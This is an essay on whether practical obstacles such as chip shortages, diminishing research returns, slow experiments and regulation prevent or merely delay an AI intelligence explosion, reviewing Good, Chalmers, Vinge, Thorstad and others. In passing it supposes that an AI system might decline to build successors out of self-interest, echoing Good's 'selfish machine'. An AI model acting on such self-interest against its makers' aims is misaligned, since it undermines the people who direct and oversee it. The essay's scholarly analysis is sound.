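# Whether practical obstacles to an intelligence explosion rule it out or only delay it

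## What the hypothesis claims and what could stand in its way

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, and the process quickly produces superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the most capable humans across cognitive tasks. Many writers call this the singularity. The idea dates from the early decades of computing. Many of the objections to it are practical, such as that chips are scarce, experiments take time, ideas get harder to find, and governments may intervene.

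If the facts behind one of these objections are right, they might mean that an explosion will never happen. They might also mean only that it will happen later than someone forecast, or that AI will become extremely capable so gradually that nobody would call the process an explosion. It is easy to argue for one of these conclusions and end up believing another, so it matters exactly what the hypothesis is.

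The supposed explosion would come from recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI helps to make better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can run this loop together, without a single program that rewrites its own code, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The loop can also run slowly or gradually stop, without leading to an explosion. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), AI has made substantial progress on particular components of self-improvement but shows nothing close to the self-sustaining acceleration that the singularity scenario requires.

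### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make.

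An earlier version of the hypothesis includes more engineering detail. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good thought an "explosive" development in science would follow, by which he meant one far faster than any before.

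Both versions infer what would happen from what a machine could design. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned Good's confidence. A machine that could build a better one may never do so, because it lacks the parts or the interest. If it does, the new machine may be only slightly better. The reasoning also doesn't establish how long each step takes.

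Good had noticed some of these gaps in 1962. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. He wondered whether a brain above a certain size might have problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can. He also worried that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

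He also named dates. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". In the 1965 article he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, in a passage that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Both predictions were wrong, but that doesn't weaken the argument, which doesn't depend on a date.

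### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step they reject. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he pictures as standing above the cleverest person by as much as that person stands above a mouse. There are three premises:

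1. Equivalence: human-level AI will exist before long.
2. Extension: once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

The argument concludes that, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long. Each premise carries the same qualification. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision to abandon the research. Chalmers does not define a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then mean only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

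Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the last step. "Before too long" covers all three periods combined. Most advocates had made bolder predictions. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021 (he later marked the article obsolete), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

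He supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. For the extension premise, he relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, since one can improve the algorithm or train for longer, but human reproduction does not. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent, although fast emulated researchers might well find a method that is extendible.

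The amplification premise restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its maker, and δ the factor by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀. If each system can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, then after n steps intelligence has grown at least δⁿ-fold. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase and each generation gains 10 per cent, reaching it takes 49 generations (log 100 / log 1.1 ≈ 48.3). Each step depends on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings at least an equal proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He needs the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

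Forty-nine generations would take about four years at a month each, or about 245 years at five years each. Chalmers acknowledges that the induction leaves out the words "soon after". To restore them, he adds a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains, which would make the later steps faster than the step from humans to AI+. Someone could accept the induction but doubt this premise.

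### Three claims and one shortage of chips

A person who says the singularity is coming may be making any of three claims. The eventual claim is that an intelligence explosion will happen at some time. The dated claim is that it will happen within a stated period. The speed claim is that once AI can do AI research, the rise to superintelligence will be fast.

In a symposium on Chalmers's article, the economist Robin Hanson objected that its conclusion was too weak to be significant. Human IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops too, he argued, so intelligence would eventually reach any level. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that this ignores the time limit, since three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best. His own conclusion therefore has a time limit, but a very long one. A delay of ten or twenty years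 would not affect it, though the same delay would falsify most of the forecasts he was comparing himself with.

One hypothetical obstacle is that the world has too few chip factories to supply AI developers, and a new factory takes four years to build.

A delay may be enough to make a claim false if the claim includes a date. If someone says the explosion will come within three years, but it requires chips from factories that nobody has started building, the claim is false.

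The shortage is a much weaker objection to the claim that an intelligence explosion will eventually happen, because factories get built over time. To argue from the shortage that an explosion will never happen, one would need a further claim, such as that no one will ever find it worthwhile to build the factories or that the necessary materials do not exist. Such claims might be true, but they need their own evidence.

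The shortage's effect on the speed claim depends on when it occurs. If it delays the first AI that can do AI research, and factories have caught up by the time that AI arrives, the rise starts late but is as fast as it would have been without the shortage. If instead every generation of AI needs a new kind of chip from a new factory, the generation time, which is the time from one system to the successor it helps to build, cannot fall below four years. Forty-nine generations would then take at least 196 years. Superintelligence would still arrive, but the speed claim would be false.

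That last case also weakens the claim that an explosion will happen eventually. An explosion is by definition rapid, so if something keeps every possible climb slow, there will never be an intelligence explosion, even if there is one day superintelligence. Someone who says "it will happen in the end" could mean either the explosion or superintelligence. How fast a climb must be to count as an explosion is also unclear. A thirty-year climb from AI+ would satisfy Chalmers, who allows decades, while Good in 1962 expected medicine to make giant strides every month.

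### Where the argument could fail

Chalmers argues that self-amplification, correlation and manifestation together produce a singularity. Some capacity must amplify itself, other capacities that people care about must increase with it, and the systems that have these capacities must use them. An obstacle can prevent any one of these.

Structural obstacles remove the self-amplification, and Chalmers lists three. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Higher levels might exist, but humans might be below the level needed to start progressing towards them. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent improvement leads to a 5 per cent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains in that series never stop, but together they never raise intelligence more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. Chalmers regards diminishing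 returns as perhaps the most serious of the three.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott pressed this point in the symposium, objecting that the argument is unsound because a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each generation has to beat the last by at least δ. This reply correctly defends the logic, but it does not show that real machines would form a sequence that meets the definition, and Chalmers grants that one can still question that premise.

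Correlation obstacles would not stop an ability from amplifying itself, but they would make the result less interesting because other abilities might not grow with it. Programming ability, for example, might feed on itself without much effect on the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. Chalmers calls the strength of these correlations a substantive open question. He suspects there will be enough of them, partly because a superb designer can build a system with an ability that the designer lacks.

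Chalmers divides manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, into situational and motivational ones. A situational defeater is an unfavourable circumstance, such as a global war that halts technology or a lack of energy. Most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for lack of some resource, although he expects energy to last for many generations of AI+. A motivational defeater is a lack of desire to proceed or a desire to prevent progress. People might lose the inclination to build AI+, or governments might block it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, because their makers designed them that way or because they see that successors are not in their interest, which was Good's worry about the selfish machine. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacles, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

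A structural obstacle makes a premise of the argument false, while a defeater leaves every premise true because each is already qualified by "absent defeaters". When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that people may destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons before they reach a singularity, Chalmers could therefore answer "perhaps so, perhaps not" and keep his conclusion. Because that conclusion sets defeaters aside, it is not a forecast. Predicting whether an explosion will happen also requires estimating how likely the defeaters are and how long they would last.

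### Practical obstacles and objections in principle

It is more useful here to distinguish practical obstacles from objections in principle. A practical obstacle is a barrier that depends on present resources, technology, institutions or choices, so someone could in principle remove it. An objection in principle is an argument that logic, mathematics or physical law forbids the outcome whatever anyone does. If such an objection is sound and covers the outcome in question, it rules out the eventual, dated and speed claims together. A practical obstacle can do this only if there is also some reason to think that nobody will ever remove it.

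Objections in principle have to meet a high standard. Rapaport, an AI researcher, argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of thinking is not computable. He says no such argument has been generally accepted, unlike the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop (the halting problem).

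The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord offered an argument of this type in the symposium. It contrasts Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of what computers can do, with theoretical "super-Turing" machines that would compute more than any Turing machine. His main argument is that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so a chain of machines that begins with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. He adds that humans are super-Turing while AI is stuck at the Turing level, so AI cannot even match people. If he is right, more chips, money or time would not enable AI to reach superintelligence.

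Chalmers gave four replies. First, computational class does not determine intelligence: if humans are at the Turing level, then so are mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and there is no sign that Einstein was near the upper limit of intelligence at that level. Second, the theorem about creation covers only what a machine can make from its own internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If super-Turing processes exist in nature, an AI that can observe and handle physical things might use those processes to build a super-Turing machine. Third, there is little reason to think that humans are super-Turing, and Chalmers thinks the arguments from Gödel's theorems that Bringsjord has used elsewhere fail. Fourth, if humans are super-Turing, nature must contain the processes that make them so, and engineers could presumably exploit those processes too.

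The reply about computational class is the most important one. Even if the mathematics is sound, the conclusion also depends on the premise that superintelligence must involve a higher class of computation, and that premise has almost no support.

More recent limits of this kind tend to have the same gap. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a formal result that a system that only revises itself internally, however often, stays within its present computational layer. The survey also covers an argument by Zenil that language models trained on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they build symbolic models or receive a steady stream of outside information. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that an agent with limited resources cannot certify from the inside that it, or a successor, satisfies a formal definition of general intelligence, although it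 can still get measurably better at the tasks it observes. These results rule out improvement that is unbounded, sealed off from the world or self-certified, none of which an explosion requires. The improvement it requires is finite, and the systems involved can run experiments and collect data along the way. How much outside information a laboratory can obtain is again a practical question.

Physics rules out one version of the singularity: infinitely many generations of machines in a finite time. This would happen within four years if the first step took two years and each machine were both twice as fast as its maker and 10 per cent more intelligent. Chalmers concedes that finite energy alone makes this impossible, even without the limits set by relativity and quantum mechanics. Intelligence could still rise towards the physical limits, and he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere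 near them.

A law against training large models is clearly a practical obstacle, and the finiteness of energy is clearly a limit in principle. Other cases are harder to classify, as Chalmers acknowledges in his tenth footnote. Some unfavourable circumstances prevent a system from using a capacity, while others show that it never had the capacity, and resource limitations could be either kind.

The chip shortage can be described in two ways. If an AI system has a complete design for its successor but no factory to make the chips, one can say that it is able to build the successor and that circumstances prevent it. The shortage is then a situational defeater and doesn't refute the premises. One can also say that a builder without materials is not able to build, which makes the amplification premise false. Chalmers remarks that this blur will not matter much for his purposes, which is fair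 enough, since his conclusion sets defeaters aside. It matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether the shortage delays an intelligence explosion or rules it out, because the choice of label can seem to answer that question when it doesn't. The answer depends on whether someone could build the factory, how long that would take, and whether the next generation would need another one.

Diminishing returns are even harder to classify. Although Chalmers groups them with the limits of possible intelligence as structural obstacles, they may not be permanent. No theorem proves or rules out that returns to AI research will diminish fast enough to stop the loop, so researchers have to measure them. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) takes this approach to runaway growth and states conditions that can be tested against data on power, bandwidth and benchmark scores.

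Any measurement of returns reflects the methods in use at the time. Falling returns might reflect a lasting difficulty in designing minds, or they might mean only that researchers have nearly exhausted one approach and need another. The data could look the same in both cases for years. Chalmers expected new methods to keep turning up as systems grew more intelligent, but he admitted that he had no conclusive argument and that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the symposium's commentators had focused on that thesis.

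## The view that practical obstacles only delay it

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion accept that chips, money or ideas could run short, but think such problems will only delay it until people or machines solve them. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), lists four "speed bumps" on the way to human-level AI: an end to Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip), the easiest discoveries running out, a collapse of society, and a growing reluctance to build machines more powerful than people.

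Calling all four obstacles "speed bumps" implies that they are temporary. That is plausible for a slowdown in chips but much less obvious for a collapse of society. The claim needs an argument, and supporters of the view have offered several.

### What brains and evolution prove

One argument starts from the fact that intelligence already exists, which underlies Chalmers's appeals to brain emulation and evolution. Anyone who says engineers will never build something as intelligent as a person has to explain what nature did that engineers could never copy.

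Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, suggested in the symposium that complexity might defeat both arguments, because the brain might be too complex to emulate soon and evolution might have needed a history too complex to reproduce in time. Chalmers replied that by 2100 people would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allowed a second century for whatever remained of the neurons' internal structure and the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these estimates "seat-of-the-pants". They are more cautious than a report on emulation by the futurist Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which had suggested that decades might be enough.

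The evolutionary argument is weaker. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than one brain does. Chalmers replied that engineers need only a process that resembles evolution in the relevant respects, but he had no decisive argument that such a process is achievable. Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman added that intelligence might evolve only a handful of times in the whole universe. Any beings who wonder about this must live where it did evolve, so they can't infer from their own existence that it evolves easily. Chalmers thought the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses was some evidence that it is not so hard to evolve, but he relied mainly on the emulation argument.

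Emulation supports the claim that human-level AI is possible, but gives much less support to the claim that AI would rapidly rise beyond that level. Chalmers himself doubts that emulation is extendible, and there is no example in nature of a mind that designed a more intelligent one.

The claim that more intelligent designers are better designers does not fill this gap. As a commenter on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, showed, a more intelligent designer may finish any given design sooner and still take longer to build a system more intelligent than itself. Let f(x, y) be the time that a designer of intelligence x needs to build a system of intelligence y, and suppose that f(x, y) = e^(y² − x²). For any fixed target y, the time falls as x rises. But the time a designer needs to build a system one unit more intelligent than itself is f(x, x + 1)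 = e^(2x + 1), which grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, with each generation. If the first such step took a month, the tenth would take more than five million years.

The commenter invented this function to make a logical point, and it may be nothing like the real one. Still, it is consistent with everything that can be proved from brains and evolution.

### Centuries to spare

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI was a long way from human level, and that designing anything beyond human level would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that the distance casts doubt on forecasts of human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but little doubt on forecasts of it within centuries. He also argued that people could emulate a brain by brute force without complete self-knowledge, then work out the theory by experimenting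 on the emulation. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

Chalmers is right about the distance, but his long time horizon doesn't support the claim about speed. Engineers may be able to build human-level AI within three centuries, but allowing that long doesn't shorten the time an AI+ system needs to build its successor.

McDermott objected to the later climb, beyond AI+, arguing that no method of improving AI is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs only a small extension, to get from human-level AI to AI+. Beyond that he counts on new methods, and he adds that designers can sometimes jump to a promising but different design instead of improving the current one step by step. The reply is fair, since McDermott had misread the role of extendible methods, but it makes the later climb depend on methods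 that nobody has invented yet.

Chalmers also argued that even if people already think with close to the best possible algorithms, speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years, and judged that it would stand at least as far above people as people stand above dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would have to think about 158 million times as fast as a person, even before counting the hundreds of colleagues. The Manhattan Project also needed plutonium, so it had to build reactors and wait for them to run, and faster thinking could not reduce that to a second.

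Vinge had a different reason to doubt that speed was enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, but the improvement would then depend on design as well as speed.

### Many routes and a lasting incentive

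An obstacle that blocks one approach may leave others open. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through intimate connections with computers, and biologists might improve the human brain. He took the number of routes as another reason for confidence that greater-than-human intelligence would be achieved.

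Having several routes protects only against obstacles that the routes don't share. Vinge noted that three of his four depend largely on better computer hardware, so a hardware failure could block all three. A minority at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Another minority put the gap at three. Vinge wrote that if the larger figure was right, there might never be a singularity. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Progress would then end in what looked like a golden age, with very powerful machines that never woke up.

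The shortfall alone would only delay an intelligence explosion. Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings, which would take about 66 years if computers double in speed every two years. A gap of three orders of magnitude would take about 20 years. Vinge's case for "never" rather than "late" also depends on the doublings stopping.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) make a more recent version of the many-routes argument in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They describe three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or uses robots to build more chips. If software improvements alone cannot sustain an explosion, adding better chip designs might be enough, and if not, adding more factories might be. They estimate that once AI does all the relevant work, progress has about a 50 per cent chance of accelerating through software alone, 75 per cent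 through software and chip design together, and 90 per cent through all three. These estimates exclude human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict, so the overall chances are lower.

The later loops are also slower. Training a new model takes about three months, bringing new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years. An obstacle that blocks the software loop may therefore leave an explosion likely but less sudden. Every loop eventually levels off. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* allows that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physical limits do.

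A route also has to be practical. In the symposium, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted people to discuss the singularity less abstractly, because he thought AI research was close to reaching it. His candidate route was the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess it fully, but he was wary because the implementation lagged so far behind the theory. He asked for evidence that a version capable of leading to an explosion was likely to be practically possible within, say, the next century. He is right to treat impracticality as a reason for caution, because a long list of routes that work only on paper would not justify much confidence that one of them will work in practice.

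Supporters of the delay view expect people to keep trying because the rewards are so large. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures somebody else gets it first. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that, for much the same reason, the US government would not try to prevent AI+.

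An incentive explains why people keep trying, but doesn't show that they will succeed. Alchemists had an excellent reason to turn lead into gold, and they tried for centuries with methods that could never have worked. Vinge's sentence also depends on what "can" means. If it means that no law of nature forbids a singularity, it doesn't follow that one will happen, because many possible things never do. If it means that people will have overcome every obstacle, the sentence is close to true by definition.

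### Sandberg's list of limiting factors

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by Loosemore and his fellow AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), gives a more detailed defence, answering seven possible obstacles one at a time. Sandberg had suggested them after a workshop on intelligence explosions, when he asked an email list what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. They were economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and speed-of-light delays.

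Sandberg had asked about speed, but Loosemore and Goertzel mostly addressed whether these factors could prevent an explosion. They assumed that somebody had already built an AI able to understand its own design and work in an AI laboratory. By an explosion they meant a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence. They were willing to call even a century-long climb "an explosion of sorts", so few delays could count against their view.

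They treated economic growth and investment together. They argued that an AI that could do research would attract money even in a stagnant economy, and that rival governments would spare no effort to get ahead, as the United States had done with the Apollo programme. Investment in general AI was weak in 2011, but they thought a "permanent winter" was too unstable to be believable. They were right about that, as by 2025 Davidson and colleagues reported that NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months.

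Experiments are harder to speed up. Loosemore and Goertzel granted that some may take a fixed time however many people work on them. But they observed that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of research staff, not about the slowness of physical processes. It would be a strange coincidence if the supply of scientists and the speed of experiments had begun to limit research at the same time, so the limit set by experiments probably lies further ahead. A more intelligent experimenter might also find a quicker test, such as a set of tiny experiments that avoids the wait for a silicon crystal to grow.

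This is a good argument that more intelligence would speed up research, but a poor one that the speed-up would continue to 1,000 times human level, because ending the shortage of scientists could make experiments the new bottleneck. Suppose a project needs nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for an experiment. If the thinking goes a thousand times faster, the nine months shrink to about six and a half hours, but the project still takes a month. Loosemore and Goertzel conclude that a thousand years of science might arrive in one year, assuming the speed of physical experiments doesn't become a significant factor. Sandberg had included experiments on his list because their speed might become significant.

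On software complexity, they answered that an AI could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware. In the LessWrong discussion *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a reader objected that hardware design may be difficult in the same way, because it involves tasks such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. The work of finding an exact answer appears to grow explosively with the size of the problem, so each improvement in hardware might give less help with the next. The reader had come to think this barrier less serious than it first seemed. Engineers can often settle for approximate answers, but an AI that moved from software to hardware would still have to deal with complexity.

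Loosemore and Goertzel conceded more on hardware. If the first AI of this kind needed a world-class supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of them with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. Only a few copies of the AI could then work on the next generation, so the explosion would start slowly. As hardware became cheaper, there would be more copies, which would design better hardware, and the pace would pick up. This is a persuasive case for delay if hardware keeps getting cheaper while there are too few AIs to make much difference.

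Bandwidth could limit communication between AIs or inside a single one. They saw little problem between AIs, because researchers can divide the work into separate parts. Inside an AI, a component such as working memory might need a connection between every pair of its elements, so the wiring would grow much faster than the memory. They accepted that this might limit the depth of an AI's thought, but expected its speed to rise by several orders of magnitude first. They gave a similar answer about the speed of light. Signals in the brain travel so slowly that copying its design in silicon and copper might make it a thousand times faster, which they would count as an explosion.

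Their answers on software, bandwidth and light therefore all assume that an AI of human ability could be sped up about a thousandfold. That is reasonable for an AI whose parts work at the speed of neurons. But if an AI already needed the fastest available chips to match a person's speed, it could not be sped up that much, and all three answers would fail.

They also considered an obstacle not on Sandberg's list, that human-level intelligence might require quantum computing. They saw no evidence for this, and said that even if true it would "merely delay" the explosion while engineers developed the hardware. The reply works for ordinary quantum computers, which engineers were already trying to build, but not for a brain that exploits some unknown physics. They dismissed that suggestion as having no foundation in current science.

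### Obstacles that stand in the way of their own removal

Several of these answers assume that AI will remove the obstacles itself. Chalmers does the same when he says that AI+ systems are likely to develop new ways of exploiting energy. In the LessWrong discussion, another reader objected that an AI has only its current intelligence to work with, so if it needs nanotechnology to run experiments quickly, it has to invent nanotechnology using slow experiments. The reader added that people also use their intelligence to build faster computers, and nobody calls that an explosion.

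This objection rules out relying on AI to remove any obstacle that keeps AI too weak to remove it. In Vinge's golden age, for example, hardware stops improving because nobody can automate its design, and the AI that could automate it would need better hardware to run on. People might still find a way out, but without help from a superintelligence, which wouldn't exist yet.

Other obstacles don't create this kind of trap. An AI can design a better circuit without being able to do everything a human researcher does. Chalmers notes that the path to superintelligence could in principle start from a system far below human level, as long as that system could improve itself or design better ones. Chip-designing programs might therefore ease a shortage of computing power long before anyone had an AI that could set off an explosion. To defend the delay view, one would have to show that people and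 AI systems could remove each obstacle using only the abilities they would have while it was still in place.

### "Absent defeaters" and the teaching explosion

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument in New York and complained that every premise came with the words "absent defeaters". He understood a defeater to be more or less anything people or nature could do to hinder the development of AI. He thought that without a proper classification of defeaters, the argument amounted to saying that something is true unless something proves it isn't.

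Chalmers maintains in the published article that the notion of a defeater is "highly constrained". It excludes structural obstacles such as diminishing returns, which would refute a premise. He also sorts defeaters into types, as Pigliucci had wanted. This answers Pigliucci's complaint that the claim is empty, but only for people who keep to the definition. Someone who explains every missed forecast by finding a new defeater is still making an empty claim.

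A teacher in an audience at Berkeley pointed out to Chalmers that what is true of designing machines may also be true of teaching people, and Chalmers wrote this up as a possible parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow.

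He suggested that this might go wrong because ordinary training may never produce a superteacher. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limits of the brain may make returns diminish. A defender of Good can reply that AI design is different, since an engineer can rebuild the machine while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. That may well be true, but it is a claim about machines and brains that the form of Good's argument doesn't establish.

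The arguments that practical obstacles only delay an intelligence explosion also apply to teaching. Great teachers exist, so great teaching is possible. There are many ways to teach, and parents and governments have strong reasons to want better ones. Good teachers can help solve the problems of education, and people have worked on those problems for thousands of years. Yet there has been no teaching explosion, and few people would say that practical obstacles are only delaying one. The most likely explanation is that each generation of teachers improves the next by too little. Yudkowsky identifies the key issue for AI as the corresponding quantity, the return on reinvesting intelligence in producing more intelligence. If that return is too low, removing every shortage on Sandberg's list will not produce an explosion.

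## The view that slower growth refutes the hypothesis

Supporters of the delay view think an obstacle that slows the growth of intelligence only makes the explosion take longer. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, instead counts whatever slows that growth as evidence against the hypothesis, because he reads it as a claim about how fast intelligence grows. He grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow.

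### A claim about growth

Thorstad, following the editors of a 2012 anthology, says that any singularity hypothesis names a quantity and predicts that its growth will accelerate and cause a radical break in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems, which grows until the systems are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

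Whether growth is accelerating depends on how one measures it. Something that grows exponentially, such as by doubling every two years, adds more units each year, but its percentage growth stays the same. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises too, and the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. Thorstad says most authors had something faster than exponential growth in mind, although he notes that Chalmers did not. Yet he summarizes the hypothesis as involving "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth", so an exponential rise seems to count as an explosion in some parts of his article and not in others.

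Thorstad also stresses that the growth has to last, and uses world population as a warning. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make it infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth slowed because people had fewer children, and the slowdown was not just a delay on the way to an infinite population.

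Population could never have become infinite, however, so the failure of that forecast is weaker evidence than it seems. A hyperbolic curve can describe growth well for a long time before it breaks down. The fact that population has only about doubled since 1975 is more informative. The corresponding question for AI is how far intelligence would rise before its growth levelled off, which population figures don't show.

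### Reasons to expect growth to slow

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the hypothesis. One is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The other four are factors that could slow growth.

He expects good ideas to become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. He thinks AI researchers would face the same pattern, because the difficulty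 comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

The semiconductor figures also show that chip capacity kept doubling about every two years throughout that period, a roughly three-million-fold rise, because the industry increased its effort enough to offset diminishing returns. Thorstad replies that nobody can keep increasing effort like this. He reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others think it already has.

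He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He suggests that some software components may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. He finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

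His next reason is physical constraints. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy, which can overheat the chip. New factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad allows that engineers may sometimes find new resources or methods, but he expects growth to slow while they look, "and perhaps even thereafter". The slowdown would be a lasting limit rather than a delay only if it continued after a successful search, and his main support for that is the analogy with Moore's law.

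### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

His remaining reason is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. He expects many readers to find it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags behind hardware in this way, exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

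The philosopher Toby Ord points out a problem with the chess and Go results in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Researchers measure strength at these games with Elo ratings, which are the logarithm of a more basic measure that compares players by their odds of beating each other. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year.

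Both descriptions are correct, so the ratings can't show whether exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in ability or whether ability has exploded. Tests scored as percentages have a different problem, because a score that can't exceed 100 can't grow exponentially for long.

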